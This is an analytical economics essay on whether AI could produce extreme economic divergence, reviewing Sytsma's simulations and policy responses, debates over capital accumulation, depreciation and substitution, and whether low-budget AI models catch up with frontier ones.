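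He used an income ratio of 100:1 within twenty years as a benchmark for extreme divergence. To reach that ratio from parity, the leader's income would have to grow about 26% a year relative to the follower's. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire income to match one year of the leader's hardware spending.

| Head start | Lead shrinks, fast capital | Lead shrinks, slow capital | Reaches 100:1, fast capital | Reaches 100:1, slow capital |
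|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

Of all 4,000 simulations, about 21% converged and 51% reached the 100:1 benchmark. In the other 28%, the lead was in a divergent regime but hadn't reached 100:1 by the end.

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common, but it hardly affected how many leads shrank. This follows from the equations, although Sytsma presents it as a result of the simulations. The two conditions contain no term for the head start, so a longer one can't turn a shrinking lead into a growing one. It just makes every later gap larger. The small differences in the shares of shrinking leads are about what one would expect from drawing 500 new sets of values each time.

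The longest head starts are also very generous assumptions. With φ and ξ in the middle of their ranges, 24 months of outside advantage would add about 1 to both the technology gap and the deployment gap, before any feedback or diffusion. With fast capital, that alone gives an income ratio of more than 7:1, which is over 40% of the way to 100:1 on a log scale.

Of the 2,024 simulations that reached the benchmark, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. Another 80 reached it through the hardware loop and two through the development flywheel. The flywheel route is rare because it soon runs into a hardware shortage, as in the worked example. Sytsma put every case with a positive λx into the first group, however small the value, so in some of them the other loops may have contributed much of the progress toward the benchmark.

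With self-reinforcing technology, the median time to 100:1 was about ten years, and some simulations took only three, according to Sytsma's summary. Without it, the median was about 14.5 years.

### How much the ranges decide

These shares depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they don't show that AI will more likely than not make one economy a hundred times richer than its rival. He says that the results aren't forecasts. He draws λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws are self-reinforcing before any evidence is considered. The midpoint of that range, 0.10, is also the value he gives his intelligence explosion archetype.

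The published counts make it possible to roughly separate the two kinds of simulation. If the draws matched the ranges, about 2,500 had a positive λx. All of these diverged, because within the sampled ranges a positive λx always meets both conditions, and nearly four in five reached 100:1. In the other 1,500 or so, technology diffused to the follower. About 44% of these still diverged, but only 82 simulations, between 5% and 6% of the 1,500, reached 100:1. For someone who thinks that technology gaps tend to close, that 5% to 6% is more relevant than the headline share of about half.

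In the summary, Sytsma concludes from the shares that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions". The breakdown supports this for divergence itself, but much less for a hundredfold gap within twenty years. In most of the simulations that reached this gap, a lead in technology increased its own growth rate for two decades.

Even the smaller figure depends on generous values for learning. Sytsma had no data on β or ρ, so he let both vary between 0 and 1 to avoid excluding anything important. At the midpoint, a β of 0.5 means a leader with 2.7 times the follower's deployment pulls ahead in technology by another 65% each year through experience alone, before accounting for diffusion. If ρ is also 0.5, then βρ is 0.25. When λx is negative, λxλz is at most 0.108, so typical draws easily meet the first condition, and only scarce hardware can keep the lead from widening by itself.

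The upper limit of λx has a different problem, which is that it rests on estimates from *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025). Sytsma uses their estimates that AI software progress is equivalent to doubling compute every six months, and that automated research might make this progress three to six times as fast. The doubling is a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. He picks a fourfold speed-up, which adds three times the original rate, and assumes that half of software progress matters for technology in his sense and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5.

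But that calculation yields the leader's extra growth, the amount added to the technology gap each year, whereas λx is the gap's proportional growth rate. The two are equal only when the gap is 1. If the gap starts at 1 and increases by 0.5 a year, it reaches 6 after ten years, a ratio of about 400:1. With a constant λx of 0.5, it reaches 148 over the same period, a ratio of about 10⁶⁴:1. The estimates may justify a large temporary advantage, but they don't by themselves justify a λx as high as 0.5. This limit affects most of the results because it determines how many draws are self-reinforcing, and how strongly.

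Similar caution applies to the simulations that diverged without reaching 100:1, whose average income ratio after twenty years was only 1.3:1. Sytsma counts them as cases of decisive economic advantage because the gap is widening by itself, but a 30% lead after twenty years isn't decisive in the ordinary sense, and the follower would have a long time to respond. The average probably understates the spread. Sytsma reports that lowering the benchmark to 50:1 would add about one percentage point to the share of simulations above it, and those few alone would pull an ordinary mean well above 1.3. So the figure may be a median or an average of logarithms, but either way most of these leads are small.

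### Late responses by the follower

Sytsma also asked whether a follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap after falling far behind. He took the simulations that had reached 100:1, went back to the moment when the ratio first passed 5:1, and changed some of the coefficients from then on.

He tried two policies. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to expand its hardware. At medium strength, it cuts β and μ by a fifth, increases the hardware bottleneck τ by two-fifths, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. "Ecosystem containment" tries to keep the leader's AI out of other markets through measures such as technical standards and procurement rules. It cuts β by a tenth and ρ by a fifth, and lowers λz by 0.02. The weak version of each policy makes changes half as large, and the strong version makes them one and a half times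 as large. The table shows how often each policy kept the ratio below 100:1 until year 20.

| Policy from 5:1 onwards | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, self-reinforcing technology | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Denial, other cases | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Containment, self-reinforcing technology | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Containment, other cases | 10% | 15% | 19% |

Denial works much better against the hardware loop because it weakens several links at once, and the loop depends on all of them. When strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it still delayed the gap by an average of seven years, compared with little more than one year for self-reinforcing technology. Containment did poorly in both cases. It mostly affects how widely the leader wants to use AI, and that has no effect on the second condition when hardware is the constraint.

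The contrast between 12% and 93% depends partly on how strong Sytsma assumed the policies could be. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but when λx is positive in his simulations, it averages about 0.25, so the technology gap usually still reinforces itself. A policy that could lower λx by 0.3 would have a very different effect. The 93% figure also comes from only about 80 simulations.

He concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the results for self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time if it started early and much less often if it started later. By the time the ratio is 5:1, the gap, measured on a log scale, has to double only about one and a half times to reach 100:1. The evidence is weaker in the other cases, where strong denial worked about equally well from each of the earlier starting points.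 In those cases, strong denial at 5:1 succeeded three times as often as weak denial, so force mattered a great deal.

The exercise also assumes that the follower can carry out these policies. An economy with a fifth of the leader's income per person might not control the chips or the export markets that denial and containment require, unless it had allies or an important place in the supply chain. Sytsma's model has only two economies and leaves out alliances.

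### If catch-up gets stronger as the gap grows

Coefficients like λx stay the same in these equations whether the leader is 10% or a hundred times ahead, a weakness shared by the equation for Anna and Ben. If catch-up strengthened with the gap, as Sytsma accepts it might, fewer leads would start to widen, and those that did would settle at a finite size.

How large the gap becomes depends on how quickly catch-up strengthens as the gap grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap is measured as the natural log of the ratio between leader and follower, and that a small gap grows at 10% a year. If this rate falls by two percentage points for each unit of the gap, growth stops at a gap of 5, or a ratio of about 150:1. If it falls by ten percentage points, growth stops at a gap of 1, or about 2.7:1, which would be much less of a problem for a follower. The twenty-year results would also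 change, because a lead that stops at 2.7:1 never reaches 100:1.

Catch-up doesn't necessarily get stronger as the gap widens, however. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib, 2003) compared two patterns using data on countries from 1960 to 1995. In one, followers always gain on the leader through diffusion. In the other, productivity can grow more slowly in a country with too little human capital than in the leader, so the countries furthest behind may fall further back. The data supported the second pattern. A follower that is far behind has more to copy but may be less able to copy it. Sytsma's constant coefficients lie between these two possibilities.

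### If AI can't fully replace people

The assumption of perfect substitution matters because, without it, an economy might run short of people however much AI it had. Sytsma replies in an appendix that relaxing the assumption would change the speed and size of the divergence without ruling it out. He replaces the simple sum of human and AI labour with a formula in which the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, can take other values:

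labour per person = (1 + A^ε)^(1/ε), where ε = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here A is the amount of AI work per person, measured in units of human work. When AI work rises by 1%, labour rises by A^ε ÷ (1 + A^ε) per cent, and the strength of the loops depends on this figure. Sytsma argues that it is small while people still do most of the work, which weakens the loops that run through deployment. As AI does more of the work, the figure rises towards one, and the model behaves as it did with perfect substitution.

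That is correct if human and AI labour are gross substitutes. With σ = 2, an extra 1% of AI work adds 0.5% to labour when people and AI do equal amounts, and 0.91% when AI does a hundred times as much. If they are gross complements, this gain shrinks as AI does more. With σ = 0.5, it falls from 0.5% to 0.01% over the same range. Even unlimited AI could then only double the amount of labour the economy had when people and AI did equal amounts, because the remaining human tasks would limit the total. The appendix considers only values of σ above one, so it doesn't address the objection that some tasks will always need people.

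Even then, a leader could pull ahead if its technology also made human workers more productive, since x multiplies both kinds of labour. But a lead in deployment would lose most of its direct value, and the leader would lose much of the income that is supposed to pay for its next round of hardware.

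## The case that falling returns and obsolescence halt accumulation

Trammell and Patel's prediction requires that machines can replace workers and that owners keep finding it worthwhile to build more machines, however many already exist. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) considers the second assumption extreme in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* He finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, but the share could rise from 30% to 70% and then stay there. He argues that it can approach 100% only if capital grows without limit, and that rapid progress in AI may prevent this by making last year's machines obsolete.

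### Where accumulation stops

The marginal product of capital is what one more unit of capital adds to a year's output, and it is the most a firm will pay to rent that unit. It usually falls as capital accumulates, because there are fewer workers per machine or because, as Albrecht points out, customers will pay less for the trillionth chip. Savers want a return that covers depreciation plus their impatience, which is the extra return they require for putting off spending. Albrecht puts impatience at 3–5% a year and calls depreciation plus impatience the hurdle rate. Owners add capital until its marginal product falls to the hurdle rate.

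Whether they ever reach that point depends on how far the marginal product falls. Economists often use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = A × [α × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is a year's output, K is capital and L is labour. A is productivity, so doubling A doubles the output from the same inputs. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much capital matters relative to labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. (At σ = 1 the formula breaks down, and economists use its limit, Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α).) The marginal product of capital is then

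α × A^((σ−1)/σ) × (Y ÷ K)^(1/σ)

Suppose that owners keep adding capital while the number of workers stays the same. If σ is below one, the shortage of workers puts a ceiling on output, so Y ÷ K falls to zero and takes the marginal product with it. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but output still grows more slowly than capital and the marginal product again falls to zero. If σ is above one, labour's contribution eventually becomes negligible next to capital's, and output becomes almost proportional to capital. The marginal product then stops falling at a floor:

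floor = A × α^(σ/(σ−1))

Capital can grow without limit only if this floor is higher than the hurdle. The economy then comes to resemble an AK model, named after its production function Y = A × K, in which every extra unit of capital adds the same amount of output. The floor corresponds to A.

As an invented example, suppose A = 1, α = 0.4, and there is initially one unit each of capital and labour. The capital share and the marginal product both start at 40%. With impatience of 4%, the hurdle is 9% if capital depreciates at 5% a year and 24% if it depreciates at 20%. The table gives the capital share at which accumulation stops.

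| σ | Floor | Capital share, 5% depreciation | Capital share, 20% depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 31% |
| 1 | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 1.25 | 1% | 58% | 45% |
| 2 | 16% | Never stops, approaches 100% | 67% |

With σ = 1.25, machines replace workers fairly easily and the capital share rises, but accumulation still stops whether depreciation is 5% or 20%. It continues forever only if σ is above about 1.6 with 5% depreciation, or about 2.8 with 20%. Better technology lowers these thresholds. If the level of technology, A, doubled, the floor at σ = 2 would be 32%, which is above both hurdles.

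The 67% capital share in the last row overstates how well the owners do, because it includes the cost of replacing worn-out and obsolete equipment. By the time accumulation stops, capital has grown ninefold and output has risen from 1 to 3.24, but 1.80 of that output goes to replacement. Of the remaining 1.44, workers get 1.08 and owners get 0.36, or 25%, which is the same share of income net of depreciation that owners had at the start. When equipment has a short life, a rise in the capital share can consist entirely of replacement costs.

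The threshold also holds only if people save much more when returns are high. With a floor of 16% and 5% depreciation, capital in the standard model eventually grows at 7% a year (if people value each percentage increase in their consumption equally), which requires them to save three quarters of all income. If they saved only a fifth, new investment would be 3.2% of the capital stock each year, which is less than depreciation, so accumulation would stop. Albrecht notes in a footnote that accumulation continues in this case only if the saving rate times the floor exceeds depreciation. With a saving rate of 20% and 5% depreciation, the floor would have to be above 25%.

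Gaps between fortunes can keep widening after total capital stops growing. If the net return settles at 4%, someone willing to save for a 2% return still wants to buy more capital, while someone who requires 6% wants to sell. Ownership can therefore keep moving towards the most patient people, although the low return makes this slower than in Trammell and Patel's examples.

### Past estimates of substitution

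Historical estimates of σ support Albrecht's argument. Knoblach and colleagues (2019), whom Trammell and Patel cite, reviewed 2,419 estimates from research spanning 1961 to 2017. Their review agrees with Oberfield and Raval (2021), who studied individual firms and industries and found that the marginal product of capital tends to fall quickly as more capital becomes available. Albrecht says most estimates are well below one. If σ stayed there, the floor on the marginal product of capital would be zero, and without further technological progress accumulation would stop at any rate of depreciation.

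But these estimates come from economies in which machines could do only some of the work. They measure how readily a firm buys another lathe or computer when wages rise, given that someone still has to operate it. A machine that could also do the operator's job would change the production function, so a σ estimated from the old one might no longer apply. Pascual Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computing power can perform all economically valuable work. As computing power expands, the economy automates every task that would otherwise hold back growth, though people may keep doing some inessential ones. Output then becomes the sum of what compute and people contribute. Wages approach the cost of the compute needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

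Restrepo's result removes the objection based on past values of σ, but it describes what happens as compute expands, and Albrecht asks whether owners will keep paying for that expansion. Trammell and Patel acknowledge in a footnote that capital has to be able to outgrow its depreciation, but they don't estimate whether it would. On 9 January 2026, the day after Albrecht's reply, they added their definition of full automation, which includes abundant capital as a condition. This makes the essay more precise, but it also means they assume part of what Albrecht disputes.

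A high σ for a decade or two wouldn't settle the matter either, because σ may change as capital accumulates. In another footnote, Trammell and Patel imagine that each worker can use only a certain number of machines, and any more are worthless. An economy with fewer machines per worker than that could add capital for years with no fall in returns, but returns would collapse once it reached the limit. Someone who estimated σ before the collapse would wrongly infer a floor under returns.

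Albrecht calls the outcome in which labour's share reaches zero a "knife-edge", and says the AI policy researcher Séb Krier reached basically the same conclusion. But in the formula above, this outcome does not require a precise value of σ, since any value above 1.6 produces it when depreciation is 5%. Albrecht's argument is stronger when he says that Trammell and Patel skip the intermediate outcome, in which machines replace workers easily but accumulation still stops. An economy could remain in that state for a long time even if it were on its way to full automation.

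Krier argues from comparative advantage that there is some work for a person to do as long as a person working with AI achieves even slightly more than the AI alone. He expects this to last until AI is so much better that people get in its way, compute is abundant, the bottlenecks are gone and nobody wants anything done by a human, and he has suggested 10 to 20 years as a rough duration. He also warns that such long-range predictions rest on many assumptions, any of which could change the result. Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect people to keep earning wages, but it gives little reason to expect labour to keep its share of income. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Trammell 2026) compares people in an automated economy to Italians in the world economy, who earn more than they would if they were the only people on earth but far less than everyone else combined.

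The economist Garett Jones went further and described two cases in which abundant capital drives the *capital* share of income to zero. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) presents them as a thought experiment, not a prediction. In the first, capital and labour are close to perfect complements, so extra machines are worth almost nothing to their owners. This is the extreme version of the case at the top of the table. In the second, AI is a perfect substitute for people and becomes so abundant that, like air, it has no price. Zvi Mowshowitz correctly objected that labour would then have no price either, because nobody pays a person for work that a machine does for free. The income would have to go to some third input, such as land.

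### How fast machines lose value

Albrecht argues that the progress which makes workers easier to replace also makes machines go out of date. A chip might wear out at 5% a year, but if next year's model is much better, obsolescence could take another 20–30% off its value. He therefore considers total depreciation of 30% a year plausible for cutting-edge AI hardware. Adding impatience of 3% gives a hurdle of 33%. For accumulation to continue, the marginal product of capital has to stay above that hurdle no matter how much capital there is. With the example's A and α, that would require a σ of almost 6.

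Albrecht assumes the 30% depreciation rate, and there is little direct evidence for it. Trammell and Patel also expect depreciation to rise, because equipment is becoming more complex and technology is advancing faster. They contrast an old rule of thumb of 5–10% a year for capital in general with a figure of 30% for graphics chips, which they take from Ostrouchov and colleagues (2020). But that study examined how long the chips in one supercomputer lasted before failing. It is weak evidence of how fast working chips lose market value, and it predates the chips now used in AI data centres. Current resale or rental prices would be better evidence.

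Even if AI chips lose 30% of their value each year, obsolescence affects accumulation differently from wear. An obsolete machine still works, unlike a worn-out one, but it is worth less because an equally good one has become cheaper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip costs $10,000, wears out at 5% a year, and will have an equally good replacement for $7,500 next year. After a year, the owner has 95% of a chip, worth $7,125. The loss of $2,875 plus 4% interest on the purchase comes to $3,275, so the chip has to earn about 33% of its price that year, the same as Albrecht's hurdle.

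Next year's buyer also has to earn 33%, but on $7,500, so the same work needs to bring in only $2,456. If prices keep falling by a quarter each year, the next two buyers need $1,842 and $1,382. Suppose chips have become so abundant that one more adds only $1,600 a year, but that this return never falls further. The first three buyers would lose money, but the fourth would not, and adding chips would remain profitable from then on. If prices stopped falling, obsolescence would stop too, and the required return would drop to 9%. So when returns have a floor, obsolescence from falling prices delays unlimited accumulation but doesn't prevent it. Without a floor, returns can fall as fast as prices do. Albrecht's case therefore depends more on whether returns have a floor than on how quickly chips lose value.

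Limits on chip technology would slow obsolescence as well as progress. An article on Econlib argues that cheap compute may be approaching physical limits. Gates on current chips are about 48 nanometres apart, and the narrowest possible gate is one carbon atom wide, about 0.34 nanometres. The article concludes that density can improve only about 140-fold, and says this is less than the fall in costs over the past two years. The estimate is rough because it compares the distance between gates with the width of a single gate, and it counts only one dimension although chips are packed in two. But if density stopped improving, the chips already in use would lose value more slowly, and owners could still build more of them.

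Capital can also grow very fast despite high depreciation if machines are productive enough. Albrecht agrees that robots which build robots would increase capital, whether by needing fewer workers, getting around shortages of materials, or making capital cheaper to produce or easier to move, but he adds that this doesn't guarantee a return above the hurdle forever. In the AK economy that Trammell describes, A is the number of robots that one robot can build in a year if it does nothing else. If A were one, and robots spent 40% of their time on building, their population would grow by 10% a year even with 30% depreciation. A 33% return, though high for an investment today, would be modest for a machine that could copy itself in a year.

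*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how much people would have to save for AI workers to make the economy grow by more than 30% a year without any improvement in technology. Using an estimate of the computation in a human brain, it puts the price of hardware and electricity for one AI worker at about $15,000. At that price, people would have to save 20% of their income if depreciation were negligible, or 40% if it were 30% a year. Some East Asian countries have saved 40%.

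The $15,000 doesn't include a body, though. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots that cost about $100,000, and say it's hard to predict how much robots would add to the cost because their prices could fall. If every AI worker needed one at that price, their formula would require a saving rate of about 83% for 30% annual growth with no depreciation. With 30% depreciation, no saving rate would be high enough. Many AI workers wouldn't need a body, and capital can grow without limit at much less than 30% a year. Still, the cost of physical machines matters at least as much here as the lifetime of chips.

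Mowshowitz finds it bizarre to ask how easily capital can replace labour (the elasticity of substitution, σ) in a world where it has already done so, or to suggest that depreciation would keep the capital share below 100%. His first objection is fair, but depreciation would still matter without workers. If robots broke down faster than they could build replacements, their number would fall every year.

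### Land and energy

Machines also need land, energy and materials, and these could replace labour as the scarce input. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who raise such limits rarely calculate how much growth the limits would allow. Trammell and Patel reply that the limits may not constrain growth until late. They cite Eden and Kuruc's (2024) estimate that natural resources receive about 5% of global income, a share that is much lower than in the distant past and shows few signs of rebounding. They expect it to approach 100% eventually if solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but perhaps not for a long time.

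Resources in fixed supply can limit accumulation even if they receive a small share of income today. For a rough calculation, suppose machines have replaced all workers, capital earns a gross return of 40%, and these resources receive 5% of income. How much capital investors can add before its return falls to the minimum they require depends on how easily capital replaces resources.

| Elasticity between capital and resources | Capital grows until return is 24% | Capital grows until return is 9% |
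|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27,000-fold | 9 trillion-fold |
| 0.5 | 7-fold | 23-fold |

If capital grew by 30% a year, a 23-fold increase would take 12 years and a nine-trillion-fold increase about 114 years. The 5% share is the same in both cases, so the timing depends almost entirely on the elasticity. Assuming a fixed supply is pessimistic, because owners can open new mines and cover more desert with solar panels. But anyone who expects resources to limit growth only late has to assume that machines can find more of them or learn to do with less.

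### Work that people want from people

Some limits would remain even if machines could make everything else in any quantity, since part of what people pay for at a concert is that a human performs. The dancers in Trammell's interview with Patel illustrated how such preferences could keep the labour share high. His essay makes the argument precise with a utility function, which assigns a number to how much people value what they consume:

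u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here K is the amount of machine-made goods, L is the amount of human services, and e is about 2.718. Machine-made goods can add up to 10 to utility, while human services can add at most 1. But prices depend on the value of the last unit, which for machine-made goods is 10 × e^(−K). With L fixed at 1, 91% of spending goes to machine-made goods when K is 1, 48% when K is 5 and about 1% when K is 10. People consume more of these goods as K grows, but the goods become so cheap that people spend hardly any of their income on them.

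This outcome doesn't require capital to stop accumulating. Standard models use one production function for everything, so a shortage of labour holds back machines and consumer goods alike. Trammell models the two separately. Robots can then build robots without human help while people still want human musicians, and the capital share falls *because* capital grows without limit. On that view, a floor above the hurdle isn't enough to take the capital share to 100%, and the formulas at the start of this debate omit a large part of the question.

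Trammell himself doubts that human services will dominate, because other things could stay scarce too, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and cleared flight paths for private jets. In the United States, mining makes up 1.2% of GDP and arts, entertainment and recreation 1.1%, with wages in the latter sector coming to less than 0.6% of GDP. Many small sectors might therefore one day dominate the economy, and most of them don't depend on human performers. Some people, he told Patel, never get enough of what capital can buy. They might want extra years of life, or might keep giving to philanthropy because they always see more good to do.

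Trammell's most original reply is that using a human service takes time people could spend on something else, and that time becomes more valuable as the alternatives improve. He notes that a rich person who prefers a driverless taxi won't take one with a driver even if the ride is free. The same could happen to concerts if machines offered entertainment that was better in every respect except that no human performed it. This argument is stronger where the human presence is a pleasant extra than where it is most of what people want, as with a friend or a priest. He also points out that labour's share could stay above zero without helping most workers, if nearly all of it went to a few star performers.

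## The case that cheaper models catch up with expensive ones

Even if buying more chips is always profitable, a rich owner gets a lasting lead in capability only if more compute keeps producing noticeably better AI. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that it won't. They expect "meek" models, which developers train or run on small budgets, to approach the performance of the best models, even while the largest developers raise their spending exponentially. If they are right, the elasticity of capability to spending falls towards zero as AI improves, and θ falls with it.

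### Two developers on one curve

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. When developers divide compute well between the size of the model and the amount of text, loss follows a scaling law:

loss = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute. L₀ is the floor on the loss, which no model can get below because text is partly unpredictable. A is the scaling coefficient, and α determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues use an α of 0.155, so doubling compute removes only about 10% of the loss above the floor.

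One analysis compares a frontier developer, who trains the best models of the day, with a low-budget developer who never spends more than $1,000 on a model. Both start with the same compute. The frontier developer then raises spending about 3.6-fold a year, the historical rate. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective. Effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year for the low-budget developer and about 14-fold for the frontier developer.

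The table shows this for an illustrative α of 0.15, with starting compute set to 1 and losses above the floor given in units of A.

| Years | Compute ratio | Frontier loss | Low-budget loss | Difference | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 47 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 605 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 366,000 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 6.8 |
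| 20 | 130 billion | 0.0004 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 47 |

At first the frontier developer's extra spending lowers its loss a lot, and the gap in loss between the two developers grows until it peaks after about 3.4 years. By then the frontier developer has much less loss left to remove, while better chips and algorithms keep lowering the low-budget developer's loss along the same curve. After ten years the frontier developer uses 366,000 times as much compute as the low-budget developer, but its advantage in loss is smaller than it was after one year.

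A smaller exponent α delays the peak without changing its height. With an older estimate of 0.057, the peak comes after nine or ten years. Faster growth in frontier spending makes the peak higher, but the difference still goes to zero.

However, the low-budget developer falls another half a year behind every year. After ten years, it has the effective compute that the frontier developer had after about five. The difference in loss shrinks because each year of progress reduces loss by less than the year before.

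The last column is harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. The low-budget developer's loss above the floor grows by 21% a year relative to the frontier developer's, so a gap in the sense used so far, the logarithm of a ratio, would widen indefinitely. The models converge if the gap is instead measured by subtracting their losses.

### Whether loss measures anything useful

Gundlach and colleagues argue that the difference in loss matters partly because it determines how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better. But their formula gives surprisingly small amounts. With their own parameters and a 5% risk of error, the observer would need about 13 tokens when the difference peaks, 30 after ten years and 220, about a paragraph, after twenty. Real users are much worse observers, but the models can still be told apart.

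Test scores are better evidence. When an S-shaped curve is fitted to relate loss to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the difference in scores between expensive and cheaper models also rises and then falls. The frontier developer's advantage lasts longer when a task requires several correct answers in a row.

Most people only want to run a model, and they may catch up sooner than people who train one. By the slowest estimate the paper cites, the price of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year. A user who can afford to run a model ten times larger gets one that took about a hundred times as much compute to train. Eventually this user can afford the best model available.

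In the paper's data, models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were quickly catching up with the best models on a harder version of MMLU. But a comparison by model size, a rough stand-in for training compute, was inconclusive, and the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

The paper also leaves open whether the argument holds for models that learn from their own trial and error or from synthetic data. Its scaling law describes models that imitate a fixed body of human text. If a developer can afford to generate new problems and train a model on them, that model might follow a different curve, with a different minimum loss.

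### Which measures converge

All three authors also worked on *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026), which concedes that the result depends on the performance measure. It calls a measure "meek" if the gap between two developers' scores goes to zero whenever their compute grows exponentially, however much their growth rates differ. All other measures are "mighty".

Any measure with a maximum is meek, because both developers approach the same maximum. Assuming growth is regular enough in the long run, a measure without a maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. A measure that grows exactly this fast leaves a constant difference between the developers, which is about 0.66 at the growth rates in the table above. Log log C rises by just 0.69 when C goes from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰, which is so slow that nearly every measure without a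 maximum is mighty in practice.

| Measure | Growth with training compute | Difference in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Falls to a floor | Goes to zero |
| Score on a fixed test | Rises to a maximum | Goes to zero |
| Win rate against a fixed opponent | Rises to a maximum | Goes to zero |
| Number of nines of reliability | Proportional to log C | Grows steadily |
| Elo rating in board games | Proportional to log C | Grows steadily |
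| Length of task completed | A power of C | Grows exponentially |

A system that is right 99% of the time has two nines of reliability, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has three. On a single step, the difference is less than one percentage point. But if a task has many independent steps and any mistake ruins the whole task, the first system has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, while the second has an even chance of finishing 693.

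Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this catch-up with data from METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. They assume that the task length at which the best models succeed half the time doubles every seven months, and that a low-budget developer was level with the frontier when GPT-4 was released in March 2023. On tasks that take a person an hour, their equations give the frontier developer an advantage in success rate that peaks at 34 percentage points in late 2026 and is under 3 points in 2033. By then, the frontier model can handle tasks about 210 times as long as the low-budget developer's model can. The researchers present this as a stylised illustration, not a forecast.

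The results also assume that the low-budget developer benefits from better chips and algorithms indefinitely. If frontier companies keep their best methods secret, convergence is slower, but it still happens as long as some progress is shared. The classification is the same if compute grows as a power of time rather than exponentially. However, the results don't establish when a difference will become small. Even on a meek measure, the frontier developer may keep a large advantage for many years.

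### What buyers pay for

The choice between these measures depends on what people want from AI. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use it to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants it to be correct each time. Since a success rate can't exceed 100%, this engineer will eventually see little difference between cheap and expensive models. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project, and keeps benefiting from more compute.

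Anna's insurance business resembles the first case. Nobody can predict exactly which houses will burn down, so even a perfect system would leave some error in her prices, and Ben's system would approach the same limit. If she used AI to run whole research projects, task length might be a better guide to what she earns. (A tiny advantage could also be worth a lot if customers all choose the best insurer, whichever measure one uses.)

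If capability means task length, the growth rates in the METR illustration give a rough estimate of the elasticity of capability to spending. They imply that 1% more effective compute lengthens tasks by about 0.49%, so doubling compute lengthens them by 40%. Multiplying 0.49 by the invented elasticity of returns, 0.5, gives a θ of about 0.24, a little above the 0.2 assumed for Anna and Ben. This estimate may be too high, because it attributes all progress to effective compute. If capability meant the score on a test that both owners' systems had nearly mastered, θ would be close to zero.

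Fogelson and colleagues consider revenue an especially important measure, because a frontier developer can keep raising its spending only if customers pay for the results. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports suggestive figures for OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. Eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run their trained parameters. Yet closed models, which only their owners can run, took 96% of the revenue from May to September 2025. The two periods are almost a year apart, and OpenRouter's customers aren't typical.

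Price differences are part of the reason. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a developer who estimated that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. Some customers evidently think the better model is worth twenty times as much. But these figures don't show whether the extra revenue covers the cost of staying ahead.

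### Train once, run many copies

A developer with a larger budget can run more copies of a model as well as train a more capable one. The model only has to be trained once, and its owner can then run as many copies as the available chips allow. Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns to scale, so doubling compute can more than double output.

The argument has two premises. With a given model, twice as much compute for running it (I) produces twice the output, because it runs twice as many copies. And developers can trade training compute (T) against running compute. A model with ten times the training compute needs 10^c times less compute to do the same work, where c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Together these imply

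output = constant × I × T^c

If c is 1, an owner who doubles both kinds of compute gets four times the output. Running more copies doubles the output, and each copy using its compute more efficiently doubles it again.

Epoch AI applies this to a simple economy in which AI systems make chips and the economy reinvests all of them. When the stock of chips and the training compute both double, the stock's growth rate rises by a factor of 2^c. If Anna and Ben each had such an economy, and Anna had twice as much of both, her stock would grow twice as fast as his. That corresponds to a θ of about 1, five times the value assumed earlier, and only very fast diffusion would stop the gap from widening.

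Several things limit this effect. The trade-off usually works only over a few orders of magnitude, and for any task, more training probably stops improving a model at some point. The calculation also assumes constant prices, although a large increase in output would lower them.

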